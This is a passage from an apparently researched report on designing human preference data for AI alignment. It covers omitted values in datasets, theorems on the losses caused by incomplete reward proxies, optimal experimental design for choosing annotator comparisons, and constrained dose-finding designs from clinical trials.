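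A useful audit therefore looks at combinations of values as well as single ones. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) ask which reply each of several principles favours. There is consensus if all the relevant principles favour the same reply, conflict if they favour different replies, and indifference if no principle is decisive. For two principles, the respective difference vectors would be something like (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Consensus pairs alone can never show how much of one principle people would give up for another, and a dataset with thousands of examples of each principle may still contain no trade-offs. Conflict seems to be common, however. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), Buyl and colleagues found that a large portion of alignment data involves conflict or indifference.

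Even when a prompt raises a value and its replies differ on it, the recorded verdict can depend on which annotators the designers keep. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### Candidate blind spots

Designers already know that people dislike catastrophes, but they need feedback to learn what people would give up to make one less likely, and public data are a poor guide to this. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues began with 211 principles and kept only those for which a language model could plausibly write a reply that broke the principle. This filter removed values about not posing an existential threat to humanity, because models refused to write replies that broke them. A preference for outcomes that people can recover from passed the filter, so milder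 forms of irreversibility are easy to ask about.

Nobody can ethically stage a catastrophe to ask about it, but refusals are a limit of the tool that writes the replies. A person could describe two policies with different risks of disaster without giving any dangerous instructions, so the gap is partly due to neglect. The section on hypothetical scenarios covers whether people can judge such descriptions well.

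Evaluability is the first obstacle to collecting feedback on effects that take years. In PRISM, people scored each reply during the conversation, before they could know what following its advice would do. Another of the 66 values is discouraging users from relying on an assistant too much. An annotator can see whether a reply encourages a lonely user to call a friend, but not whether the user is more isolated two years later. Asking more people on the same day would not help, but designers could return to the same people later. Chen and colleagues describe a study that re-recruited 530 PRISM participants after two years. The study tested how well models could be tailored to individuals, but it also shows that a long follow-up is possible. The remaining obstacles are cost and the difficulty of knowing how much of the outcome was due to the advice.

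The people who give feedback are also few, and papers often don't describe them. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators for hh-rlhf, compared with 3,603 for a dataset they collected in five countries. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed research papers and found that 77 percent of those using human raters did not give the number of raters. Some adults' values are missing only because nobody has asked them. Young children, animals and people not yet born can't answer, so designers can learn at most how much other people care about them. Even that requires annotators to compare replies that would affect these groups differently, and to know about the difference.

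People struggle to weigh large numbers of people, even though such numbers are easy to put into a question. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. If people react the same way to a harm that affects a thousand others and one that affects a million, a reward function fitted to separate judgements of each would score the two nearly equally.

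Critics dispute how general the effect is. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, pointed out that the survey also described the birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the population. Respondents may have reacted to these percentages, which hardly differ. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed other studies and found that most did detect higher payments for larger benefits. But payments can rise without rising in proportion to the benefit, and choices alone can't show whether someone failed to grasp a large number or thinks that each additional bird matters less.

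The obstacle here is partly evaluability, which depends on the form of the question. If the same person sees both numbers, they will almost certainly choose to save 200,000 birds over 2,000. That choice shows which outcome they value more, but not by how much. Measuring the difference requires asking them to trade the birds off against something else. Designers can ask such questions, so when a dataset lacks these trade-offs, it is also because designers neglected to ask.

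The hardest gap to fill concerns choices that only a far more capable system could face, such as whether to carry out a plan too complex for any person to follow. No current system can produce the options, so realizability fails, and people might not be able to judge them, so evaluability may fail too. Descriptions can cover some of these choices, but only those that someone has thought of and can explain. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also left out principles that can be judged only when a model uses tools or acts in the world. This part of the gap is easier to fill, because existing AI agents do both and designers can already collect comparisons of such behaviour.

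### What an omission costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, leaving out one value can cause unlimited loss. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The system maximizes a proxy, a stand-in for the person's utility that depends on only some of these attributes. All the attributes share resources, so once these run out, more of one means less of another.

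They prove in their first theorem that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could score better by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. This need not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable.

The second theorem covers cases where it isn't. It applies when pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible to reach or worse than any level of utility we care to name. Diminishing returns can produce this situation. Suppose the robot's owner cares about speed and privacy, and every unit of speed costs one unit of privacy. The owner's dissatisfaction with each attribute halves with every unit gained and doubles with every unit lost, so utility is −(2^(−speed) + 2^(−privacy)). The proxy contains only speed:

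| Speed | Privacy | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | About −32 |
| 10 | −10 | About −1,024 |

At first the owner gains, because the robot was too slow. Past the second row, the owner loses more from reduced privacy than they gain from added speed, but the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same pattern for a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that the proxy includes everything important.

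The theorem assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes. If a feature never varied in the feedback data, the data are consistent with any weight on it, but the usual penalty on large weights sets that weight to zero, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues without limit, but the penalty that keeps a language model close to its first-stage version may stop optimization before the losses begin.

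Omissions can be harmless for several other reasons:

- The omitted attribute can't fall far. If the robot has no camera, leaving filmed homes out of its reward function does little damage.
- The listed attribute is always worth more than what it displaces. If the owner gained 2 from each unit of speed and lost 1 from each unit of privacy, however much of either remained, a robot that pursued only speed would keep making the owner better off.
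- The system leaves omitted attributes as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy which values the listed attributes correctly at those fixed levels then matches the person's utility exactly. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

A person can also revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility improves if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, the system wastes nothing, and the system moves slowly enough between revisions. In the example, the owner would switch the proxy from speed to privacy soon after the second row. If the system can waste resources, they recommend switching it off immediately, because in the worst case it could destroy a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in speed.

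Revising the proxy works for values that designers merely neglected, because the person in the model sees the full state of the world and notices when an omitted attribute starts to decline. An owner who can't tell what the camera records would have no reason to change the proxy, even as privacy kept falling.

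## Choosing the most informative questions within the limits

Once designers know which questions they can ask and which answers they can trust, they have to decide how often to ask each question within a limited budget. Suppose one short cut in a thousand saves twenty minutes and passes one home, while the others save ten minutes for each home they pass. Designers can separate the owner's weight on time from the weight on privacy only by asking about the unusual short cut. If they pick short cuts at random, they ask about it once in a thousand questions, and they need about 110 times as many answers to learn the weight on privacy as well as designers who ask about the unusual short cut one time in three.

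To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that the owner answers with a number equal to the utility difference between a trip and staying put, plus a random error with variance 1. No parcels break in this section, so each difference vector has only two entries, time and privacy.

### Designs and their precision

A design says which questions to ask and what share of the budget each one receives. Gaivoronski and Fedorov (1984), in *Design of Experiments under Constraints*, allow the shares to be any fractions, because finding the best whole number of times to ask each question is difficult and the fractions are a good approximation when the budget is large. They also prove that, with k weights to learn, any design has an equally informative alternative with at most k(k+1)/2 + 1 different questions. For 20 weights that is 211, even if the question set contains millions.

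The information matrix M, already used to check which combinations of weights are estimable, summarizes how much a design can teach. For difference vectors d with shares s, and equally precise answers, it is:

M = s₁d₁d₁ᵀ + s₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

An ordinary short cut has the vector (1, 1) and the unusual one has (2, 1). If the unusual one receives a third of the budget, M is:

| | Time | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
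| Time | 2 | 4/3 |
| Privacy | 4/3 | 1 |

The diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are 4.5 and 9, so after n answers the variance of the estimated weight is 4.5/n for time and 9/n for privacy. More generally, the estimate of a combination of weights with coefficients c has variance cᵀM⁻¹c/n.

Designers who care about one combination of the weights can choose the shares that minimize this variance, which is called a c-optimal design. To learn all the weights, designers usually maximize the determinant of M, which gives a D-optimal design. After many answers, the plausible weights fill an ellipsoid (an ellipse if there are only two weights) whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows.

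| Design | Share for the unusual short cut | Determinant of M | n × variance, time | n × variance, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,004 |
| D-optimal | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 10 |
| c-optimal for privacy | 33% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 9 |

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that D-optimality suits reward learning because it spreads information over all directions, and a single poorly known direction can lead to a wrong ranking of replies. D-optimality also gives the same design whether someone measures time in minutes or hours. But halving a tiny variance raises the determinant as much as halving an enormous one, so designers who worry about one neglected value should check its variance separately.

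### A limit that selection cannot remove

A second district has no short cut that saves twenty minutes, but on some streets a hedge hides up to a tenth of the home. Realizable trips there intrude by 0.9 to 1 unit for each unit of time they save, and no trip saves more than one unit. The owner rates one trip at a time against staying put. This question set passes the rank test because the time-and-intrusion pairs (1, 0.9) and (1, 1) point in slightly different directions, so unlimited answers would reveal both weights.

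A geometric method shows how many answers the weight on privacy takes. It comes from a theorem that Gustav Elfving published in 1952, which *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* (2009) describes as one of the first major improvements in the field:

1. Plot the difference vector of every permitted question, together with its mirror image on the other side of the origin.
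2. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. If the number of questions is finite, the shape has flat sides.
3. Draw a line from the origin in the direction of the combination c, and find the point h × c where the line leaves the shape.
4. Write that point as a mixture of plotted points. The proportions of the mixture are the shares of the best design, and the variance is 1/(h²n).

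In the second district, the shape is a thin parallelogram with corners at (1, 1), (1, 0.9) and their mirror images. The line from the origin in the privacy direction, (0, 1), leaves the parallelogram at (0, 0.05), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, −0.9). The best design therefore splits the budget evenly between trips without a hedge and trips with the thickest hedge, and its variance is 1/(0.05²n), or 400/n.

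If designers could vary intrusion alone, by up to one unit, the line would leave the shape at (0, 1) and the variance would be 1/n. To get a standard error of 0.5, they would need 4 answers instead of 1,600. Selection does matter within the district, but much less than this:

| Questions | n × variance, privacy |
|---|---|
| One-unit trips with intrusion spread evenly from 0.9 to 1 | 1,200 |
| 90% of trips at intrusion 1, 10% at 0.9 | 1,111 |
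| Half of trips at 1, half at 0.9 | 400 |
| Intrusion varied alone, by one unit | 1 |

No selection from the district's trips can give a variance below 400/n. Choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers wouldn't help either, because with answers of this kind M depends only on the questions. The narrow range of intrusion limits precision. If the range has width r, the best variance is 4/(r²n), so doubling the width cuts the number of answers needed for a given precision to a quarter.

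Designers could also widen the question set by letting the owner compare two trips directly. Comparing a trip without a hedge to one with the thickest hedge gives the difference vector (0, 0.1) and a variance of 100/n. This is a quarter of the variance from separate ratings, because each answer contains one random error about the difference, whereas subtracting one rating from another combines two errors. To reach the same precision, designers would still need 100 times as many answers as they would if they could vary intrusion by a full unit.

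The gap is even wider if the owner only chooses between a trip and staying put, following the Bradley-Terry rule. With the owner's true weights of 3 on time and −1 on privacy, the lowest variance possible in the district is about 3,960/n, while a drive that intrudes by one unit and saves no time would give about 5/n. This is partly because the owner prefers the short cuts almost 90 percent of the time, and predictable choices provide less information.

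### Certifying a design

How can designers tell that a design is the best one available? With two kinds of trip they can work it out by hand, but a question set may contain millions of comparisons. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a theorem that provides a simple check. If the permitted difference vectors span all k weights, three statements about a design are equivalent:

- It maximizes the determinant of M.
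- It minimizes the largest value of dᵀM⁻¹d over all permitted questions.
- The largest value of dᵀM⁻¹d over all permitted questions equals k.

The quantity dᵀM⁻¹d is n times the variance with which the design predicts the answer to a question. To certify a design, it is enough to compute this number for every permitted question and confirm that none exceeds the number of weights. For the even split in the second district, the results are:

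| Question | Difference vector | n × variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit trip, no hedge | (1, 1) | 2 |
| One-unit trip, thickest hedge | (1, 0.9) | 2 |
| One-unit trip, half as much hedge | (1, 0.95) | 1 |
| Half-unit trip, no hedge | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Drive past a home without saving time (not permitted) | (0, 1) | 400 |

There are two weights and no permitted question has a value above 2, so no other choice of permitted trips can give a larger determinant. The split that was best for privacy is therefore also D-optimal, though the two don't coincide in general. If only a tenth of the budget went to the thickest hedge, the value for that trip would be 10. This is above 2, so the check would fail and show that the trip needs a larger share.

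Fedorov (1992) turns this into an algorithm in *Optimal Design Construction With Constraints II*. In each round, designers find the permitted question that would improve the design fastest, give it a small share and shrink all the other shares in proportion. This converges to the best design because the problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall.

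The last row of the table shows that such a certificate covers only the permitted questions. A design can be the best possible for its question set and still predict the owner's opinion of a forbidden question 200 times less precisely than it predicts anything permitted. Designers can use the same number, dᵀM⁻¹d, to decide how to widen the set, because the forbidden question with the largest value would raise the determinant most if they could ask it once.

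### Forbidding questions and limiting totals

A constraint can also limit how often a question is asked instead of forbidding it. Constantine's *Optimal Restricted Experimental Designs* considers both designs that allow no observations in some region and designs that only limit the share of observations taken there. Gaivoronski and Fedorov add limits on totals, such as the combined cost of all measurements. They have in mind experiments in agriculture, health services and economics, where changes can cause non-monetary losses. Cook and Fedorov (1995), in *Constrained Optimization of Experimental Design*, show that limits on cost, on the location of the questions and on the value of a second objective all fit into the same convex theory.

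Limiting a type of question can have a very different effect from forbidding it. The robot can drive past a home even when doing so saves no time, but an earlier section ruled this out because the robot would be filming neighbours only to ask a question. Suppose the neighbours agree to a limited number of these drives. The table shows the best design in the second district for each limit.

| Largest permitted share of such drives | n × variance, privacy | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 | Such drives among them |
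|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1% | 80 | About 320 | 3 |
| 10% | 9.8 | About 40 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Three drives replace almost 1,300 ratings of ordinary trips. The neighbours should decide whether this is worth the intrusion, and the theory can only be used to work out what they would get in return. The same arithmetic would apply if the question involved injuring someone instead of filming a house, but the right limit on such questions would still be zero.

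A limit on total harm can also unintentionally allow individual questions that cause severe harm. In one of Gaivoronski and Fedorov's examples, an experimenter fits a straight line by taking measurements at points between −1 and 1, subject to a limit on the average squared distance from zero. Without the limit, the single best design puts half the measurements at each end. With it, many designs tie for best. If the limit is 0.25, the experimenter can take half the measurements at −0.5 and half at 0.5, or take an eighth at each end and the rest at zero. If squared distance stands for harm, the first design causes mild harm every time and the second causes severe harm a quarter of the time. Designers who object to severe harm should therefore forbid the worst questions as well as limit total harm.

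Limiting a total has the same effect as penalizing it. Instead of limiting the drives past homes to 1 percent of questions, designers could minimize n times the variance plus a penalty weight times the share of such drives. With a penalty weight of about 6,400, the best share is again 1 percent. Fedorov proves one direction of this equivalence in general, showing that a design minimizing this weighted sum has the smallest variance of any design that causes no more harm. If another design caused no more harm and had a smaller variance, its weighted sum would be smaller too, which is impossible.

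The converse, that each limit on harm corresponds to some penalty per unit of harm, relies on convexity. If designers can mix any two designs by dividing the budget between them, the curve of lowest achievable variance against permitted harm is convex. Each point on the curve then has a straight line that touches it there and never rises above the curve, and the steepness of that line gives the penalty. With only a handful of questions, designers can't divide the budget finely enough, so some limits may have no matching penalty.

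The same equivalence holds when the second objective is another kind of precision. Designers can choose the design that best estimates the weight on privacy among those whose determinant is at least 90 percent of the maximum, or they can optimize a weighted average of the two objectives. Statisticians call the first a constrained design and the second a compound design. A limit such as "at most one question in a hundred" is usually easier to discuss with the people affected than a penalty of 6,400, because the limit has a plain meaning. The penalty is often easier to compute with, and Fedorov suggests adjusting it until the resulting total is close to the intended limit.

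### Optimal designs for preference data

Researchers have recently begun to use these methods to select which comparisons to show human annotators. Choices complicate the theory because their precision weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option, and p depends on the unknown weights. Designers can either ignore this factor or update their estimate of it as answers arrive.

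Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, ignore it, which lets them compute the whole design before collecting any answers. Their method, Dope, chooses among L questions, each with a list of K possible replies, and a person rates or ranks all the replies in a list. Since each list provides information about several replies at once, they extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to lists.

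Their guarantee for ratings is that the largest squared prediction error on any list shrinks roughly as d²/n, where d is the number of features. For rankings, the bound also grows with the sixth power of K. When lists are picked at random and only one contains information about some feature, like the one unusual short cut in a thousand, the analogous bound is roughly dL/n, where L is the number of lists. With 36 features and 2,000 lists, that is about 56 times as large as d²/n, ignoring constants.

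In their experiments, Dope reached the lowest ranking error of the competing methods with far fewer answers:

| Questions | Features | Answers with Dope | Answers with the best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, 4 replies each | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| 2,000 from the Nectar dataset, 5 replies each | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| 2,000 from an Anthropic dataset, 2 replies each | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

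The questions in the last two rows are real, but a program simulated the answers using a choice model fitted to the rankings in each dataset. The learner assumed the same form of model, so real people's choices might be harder to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues also used a random projection to compress each question and reply from 768 numbers to 6 or 10 before computing the features. If a value depends on information lost in this compression, the features would not capture it, and no choice of questions could recover it.

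*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem with a method called ODPO. A language model first generates several replies to each of many prompts, and the method then selects which pairs annotators will compare. It selects all the pairs in advance because developers rarely get answers back one at a time. A comparison between two excellent replies may be uninformative if they are nearly alike. Comparing bad replies does no harm, because only annotators see them.

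Scheid and colleagues measure success by the reward lost on the worst prompt when the learned reward function picks the reply. They prove that with T comparisons this loss is at most of the order of d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can guarantee a better order. ODPO's error therefore scales nearly optimally, but the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of nearly 18,000. The largest possible loss in their setting is 2, and with 100,000 comparisons the upper bound on the average loss falls below 2 only if there are at most three features, whereas language models have thousands. The result supports the method's logic but does not show how many comparisons a developer would need, and the paper reports no experiments that could show this.

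They also prove a negative result that depends entirely on the pool of questions. If prompts arrive one at a time and designers must choose a pair for each before seeing the next, then for some sequences of prompts every method's loss stays above a fixed level, however many answers it collects. This could happen, for instance, if a feature matters for only one prompt, so designers get just one noisy answer about it. If they could choose from the whole pool, they could ask that question repeatedly.

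Dual active learning, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes p(1 − p) into account by re-estimating the weights after each answer or batch of answers. It also selects who answers, because annotators differ in how consistently they choose the better option, and the same annotator may be more consistent about music than about law. The model multiplies the utility difference by a consistency factor β, so the information in an answer is proportional to β²p(1 − p).

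A less consistent annotator can be more informative when one option is much better than the other. With a utility difference of 2, an annotator with β = 1 provides 0.105 units of information and one with β = 2 provides only 0.071, because the more consistent annotator almost always picks the better option and so reveals little about how much better it is. With a difference of 0.5, the more consistent annotator provides more information, 0.786 units compared with 0.235. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the given conversations and annotators, their method becomes D-optimal as the number of answers grows.

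They tested this in a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 10,000 candidate comparisons, of which each method selected 1,000. The generalized variance in the table is the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix.

| How the method selects | Generalized variance (× 10⁻¹¹) | Average distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators, both D-optimal | 5.6 | 1.25 |
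| D-optimal comparisons, random annotators | 41.0 | 1.48 |
| Comparisons chosen without p(1 − p), random annotators | 462.7 | 1.84 |
| Both at random | 190,034.9 | 3.30 |

The determinant is about 34,000 times smaller for the first method than for the last, but this ratio exaggerates the benefit because a determinant multiplies the improvements in all five directions. It corresponds to standard errors that are on average 2.8 times smaller in each direction, in line with the last column. The second and third rows suggest that ignoring p(1 − p) makes the estimates moderately less precise. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive version of their own method and saw no benefit for pairs of replies, so the loss of precision seems to depend on the data.

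The gains were smaller on real conversations. Liu and colleagues selected up to 5,000 of 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM, then used each learned reward function to choose among the two to four replies that people had already scored for each prompt. With batches of 50 comparisons, the chosen replies scored 69.7 on average under dual active learning and 68.7 under random selection. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. The gap may be narrow partly because PRISM's replies often express similar values, as described earlier, and choosing among pairs can't supply contrasts that none of them contain.

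For robots and other systems that act in many steps, someone first has to produce the behaviour to be compared. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the learner explores and collects a batch of trajectory pairs without asking anyone about them. An algorithm then repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and stops once the determinant is as large as if people had compared every pair in the batch once. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63 percent of the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. People can answer all the questions in a batch at the same time.

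The learner's total loss over T rounds provably grows only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round approaches zero. In ten runs on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with preferences computed from the task's built-in reward, the method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward and used far fewer comparisons than versions without optimal design. Exploration can enlarge the pool of behaviour available for comparison over time, but only with behaviour that the environment allows.

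Each of these methods optimizes selection from a pool that it takes as given, and the guarantees are limited in the same way:

| Method | Pool of questions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | Existing lists of replies | Prediction errors on those lists |
| ODPO | Existing replies to a set of prompts | Choosing among those replies |
| Dual active learning | Existing conversations and annotators | Precision compared with other selections from them |
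| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Trajectories the learner has reached | Loss compared with the best policy in the same environment |

Such guarantees are enough for a system that will only face decisions like those in the pool, but they do not show how well the learned weights would predict people's views about anything else. The methods also do not establish whether a linear reward is a good approximation. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that selection by optimal design often relies on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network.

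### When the information matrix is singular

D-optimality cannot rank designs if the question set has an unlearnable direction. In the original district, where every short cut passes exactly one home for each ten minutes it saves, all difference vectors are multiples of (1, 1). The determinant of M is then zero for every design, so all designs tie, and M is singular, meaning it has no inverse with which to compute variances. Elfving's construction still gives the right answer. The shape shrinks to a line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the line in the direction of privacy meets it only at the origin, so the variance is infinite.

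The theory behind the preference methods mostly excludes this case by assumption. Mukherjee and colleagues' version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem requires vectors that span all directions, and Liu and colleagues assume that the best design has an invertible information matrix. Some papers also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes one harmless ambiguity. Liu and colleagues show that this may not be enough, using an example with three features. Two of the features describe only the prompt, so they cancel out and the answers reveal only the third weight. The other two weights can still change in opposite directions without changing the sum.

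Programs avoid the breakdown by adding a ridge term, a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, to the information from the answers. All the preference methods described above use one in their theory or experiments. The sum always has an inverse, so the program reports a finite variance for every weight, even those the answers contain no information about. Adding the ridge amounts to assuming that each weight is probably near zero, with a variance of 1/λ.

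The table compares the variance that a program with λ = 1 would report for the weight on privacy with the variance from the answers alone. In the second district, half the budget goes to trips without a hedge and half to trips with the thickest hedge.

| District | Answers | Variance without ridge | Reported variance with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second district, intrusion 0.9 or 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.47 |
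| Second district, intrusion 0.9 or 1 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| Original district, intrusion always 1 | 100 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| Original district, intrusion always 1 | 10,000 | Infinite | 0.50 |

After 100 answers, the two districts look almost the same, although the owner's weight on privacy is impossible to learn in the original district and only hard to learn in the other. In the original district, the program would eventually report a weight of 1 with a standard error of 0.7, when the true weight is −1. The determinant doesn't reveal the problem either. It rises from 201 after 100 answers to 20,001 after 10,000, because the answers keep adding precision about the total of the two weights.

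Liu and colleagues shrink their ridge as answers accumulate and remove it once the information matrix is invertible. The ridge then doesn't distort the final design, but the matrix can take a long time to become invertible. Their experiment with PRISM had 3,072 features, and each distinct comparison raises the matrix's rank by at most one, so the matrix could not be invertible before 3,072 comparisons, or 61 percent of the budget of 5,000. If the pool has an unlearnable direction, the matrix never becomes invertible and the ridge is never removed.

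Designers can guard against this by first running the rank test on the pool and then applying D-optimality only to the combinations of weights that the pool can reveal. If the pool is too large for an exact test, they can repeat the calculation with a weaker ridge. In the original district, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the reported variance for privacy from 0.5 to 50, while the variance for the total of the two weights hardly changes. A variance that depends this strongly on λ comes from the ridge, and more answers from the same pool will not reduce it.

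## Learning from clinical trials and engineering experiments

Doctors and engineers also have to plan experiments without some of the most informative observations, because a dose may be too toxic to give or a combination of settings may wreck a machine. Statisticians in both fields have worked out how much information is lost under such limits, and doctors have rules for relaxing the limits as evidence of safety comes in.

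### Why the most informative doses are often toxic

A phase I cancer trial looks for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which an acceptable share of patients, often between 20 and 33 percent, have a serious toxic reaction. The usual model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(toxic reaction at dose x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βx)))

Here x is usually the logarithm of the dose, and α and β are unknown. The D-optimal design for this curve gives half the patients a dose toxic to 18 percent of people and the other half a dose toxic to 82 percent. If no dose may be toxic to more than 20 percent, the best design uses doses toxic to 3 and 20 percent and needs about three times as many patients for the same precision.

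Doctors don't know the curve in advance, so they don't know exactly which doses to forbid. Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger (2003), in *Bayesian Optimal Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, therefore make the restriction depend on current beliefs. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, describe the method for patients who arrive one at a time:

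1. Treat a small initial group and use their reactions to update a probability distribution over α and β.
2. Define a maximum acceptable dose m, for example the dose that is toxic to 33 percent of patients. Its value is uncertain because the curve is.
3. Exclude every dose x for which P(m < x) is greater than a small number ω.
4. From the remaining doses, give the next patient the one that is expected to add most to the precision of the estimates, averaged over all the curves that are still plausible.
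5. Update the distribution and repeat.

Suppose the doctors' beliefs about m follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 20 mg. With ω at 5 percent, they can give up to 67 mg. If data from later patients halves the standard deviation without changing the mean, the limit rises to 84 mg because the doctors need a smaller safety margin, even though the drug is no safer.

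### Forbidding ineffective doses as well

Some newer cancer drugs work best below the maximum tolerated dose, so trials increasingly measure benefit and toxicity together. *LORDs* (Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong, 2025) examines designs for such trials using the continuation-ratio model, which has three possible outcomes: a toxic reaction, a benefit without toxicity, or neither. One logistic curve gives the probability of toxicity at each dose, and another gives the probability of benefit among patients who have no toxic reaction. The best dose is the one with the highest probability of benefit without toxicity.

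Their ethical constraints set a ceiling on the dose and sometimes a floor. The ceiling is the maximum tolerated dose, defined here as the dose that is toxic to 20 percent of patients. The floor is the dose at which 20 percent of patients have neither outcome. The range between them is called the therapeutic window. The table shows how much efficiency is lost by adding the floor in four scenarios with available doses from 0.3 to 320 mg. An efficiency of 0.5 means that a trial needs twice as many patients for the same precision.

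| Scenario | Therapeutic window | Efficiency for both curves | Efficiency for the best dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow window | 2.5 to 80 mg | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Wide window | 0.8 to 160 mg | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Safe drug | 80 to 963 mg | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Toxic drug | 0.4 to 1.1 mg | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The wide window loses the most on both curves. Most doses inside it benefit nearly everyone, so the outcomes are predictable, and the doses that would show where the benefit begins are below its lower limit. The width of a permitted range is therefore a poor guide to how much can be learned from it.

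These efficiencies don't show how many more patients the dose ceiling requires, because the reference designs already obey it. With the narrow-window curves, removing the ceiling and allowing doses up to 320 mg, which is toxic to half of patients, would reduce the number of patients needed by a little over a quarter. To interpret any reported efficiency, readers need to know which restrictions the reference design already includes.

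Sverdlov and colleagues also compare their designs with a simple up-and-down rule. Under this rule, the next patient gets a higher dose after a neutral outcome, the same dose after a success and a lower dose after a toxic reaction, and never a dose whose estimated toxicity is above the limit. For the narrow window:

| Design | Successes, compared with giving everyone the best dose | Efficiency for both curves | Efficiency for the best dose |
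|---|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down rule | 98% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Most precise about the best dose, within the window | 96% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Most precise about both curves, below the ceiling | 85% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The up-and-down rule is good for the patients in the trial but yields little information, because nearly all of them get similar doses. Accepting a success rate two percentage points lower makes the trial four times as informative about the best dose, but this calculation assumes the statisticians already know the true curves. Sverdlov and colleagues suggest starting a real trial with something like the up-and-down rule and switching to an estimated optimal design later.

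Their most striking result comes from adding a dose. In the safe-drug scenario, even 320 mg is toxic to only 0.4 percent of patients, and the best dose, 417 mg, is above the range. Adding one dose of about 1,000 mg, which is toxic to 23 percent, makes the trial 5 times as efficient for both curves and 28 times as efficient for the best dose. Reallocating patients among the original nine doses could not achieve this.

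### The price of each constraint

Filová, Somogyi and Harman (2025), in *Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments under Linear and Sparsity Constraints*, show how to calculate the best design when many constraints apply at once and each dose must go to a whole number of patients. Their example uses the same kind of model with 100 patients and 101 possible doses, numbered 0 to 100. A failure is a toxic reaction or a lack of benefit. Each row of the table keeps all the constraints above it and adds one:

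| Constraint added | Efficiency | Expected failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 1.00 | 49.4 | 712 |
| At most 40 expected failures | 0.98 | 40.0 | 598 |
| Cost of at most 500 | 0.96 | 39.8 | 499 |
| At least six different doses | 0.95 | 39.8 | 500 |
| Doses at least ten units apart | 0.94 | 39.5 | 500 |
| 10 to 25 patients on each dose used | 0.89 | 36.9 | 500 |

Preventing nine failures loses only 2 percent of the efficiency, less than the 5 points lost to the final rule about group sizes. The loss from each constraint is worth calculating, because someone looking at the list might have guessed that preventing the failures would lose more.

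The failure limit lowers efficiency only a little because it applies only to the total number of failures. The design that meets it still gives 19 patients dose 89, which is toxic to 76 percent of people. In the final design, 14 patients still get a dose that is toxic to 69 percent. If no patient could get a dose that is toxic to more than 20 percent, the best possible efficiency with 100 patients would be about two thirds, even without the other constraints. Protecting each person therefore lowers efficiency much more here than limiting the total harm does, and readers couldn't tell which of the two was done from a report that mentioned only "a safety constraint".

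### Enlarging the permitted set during a trial

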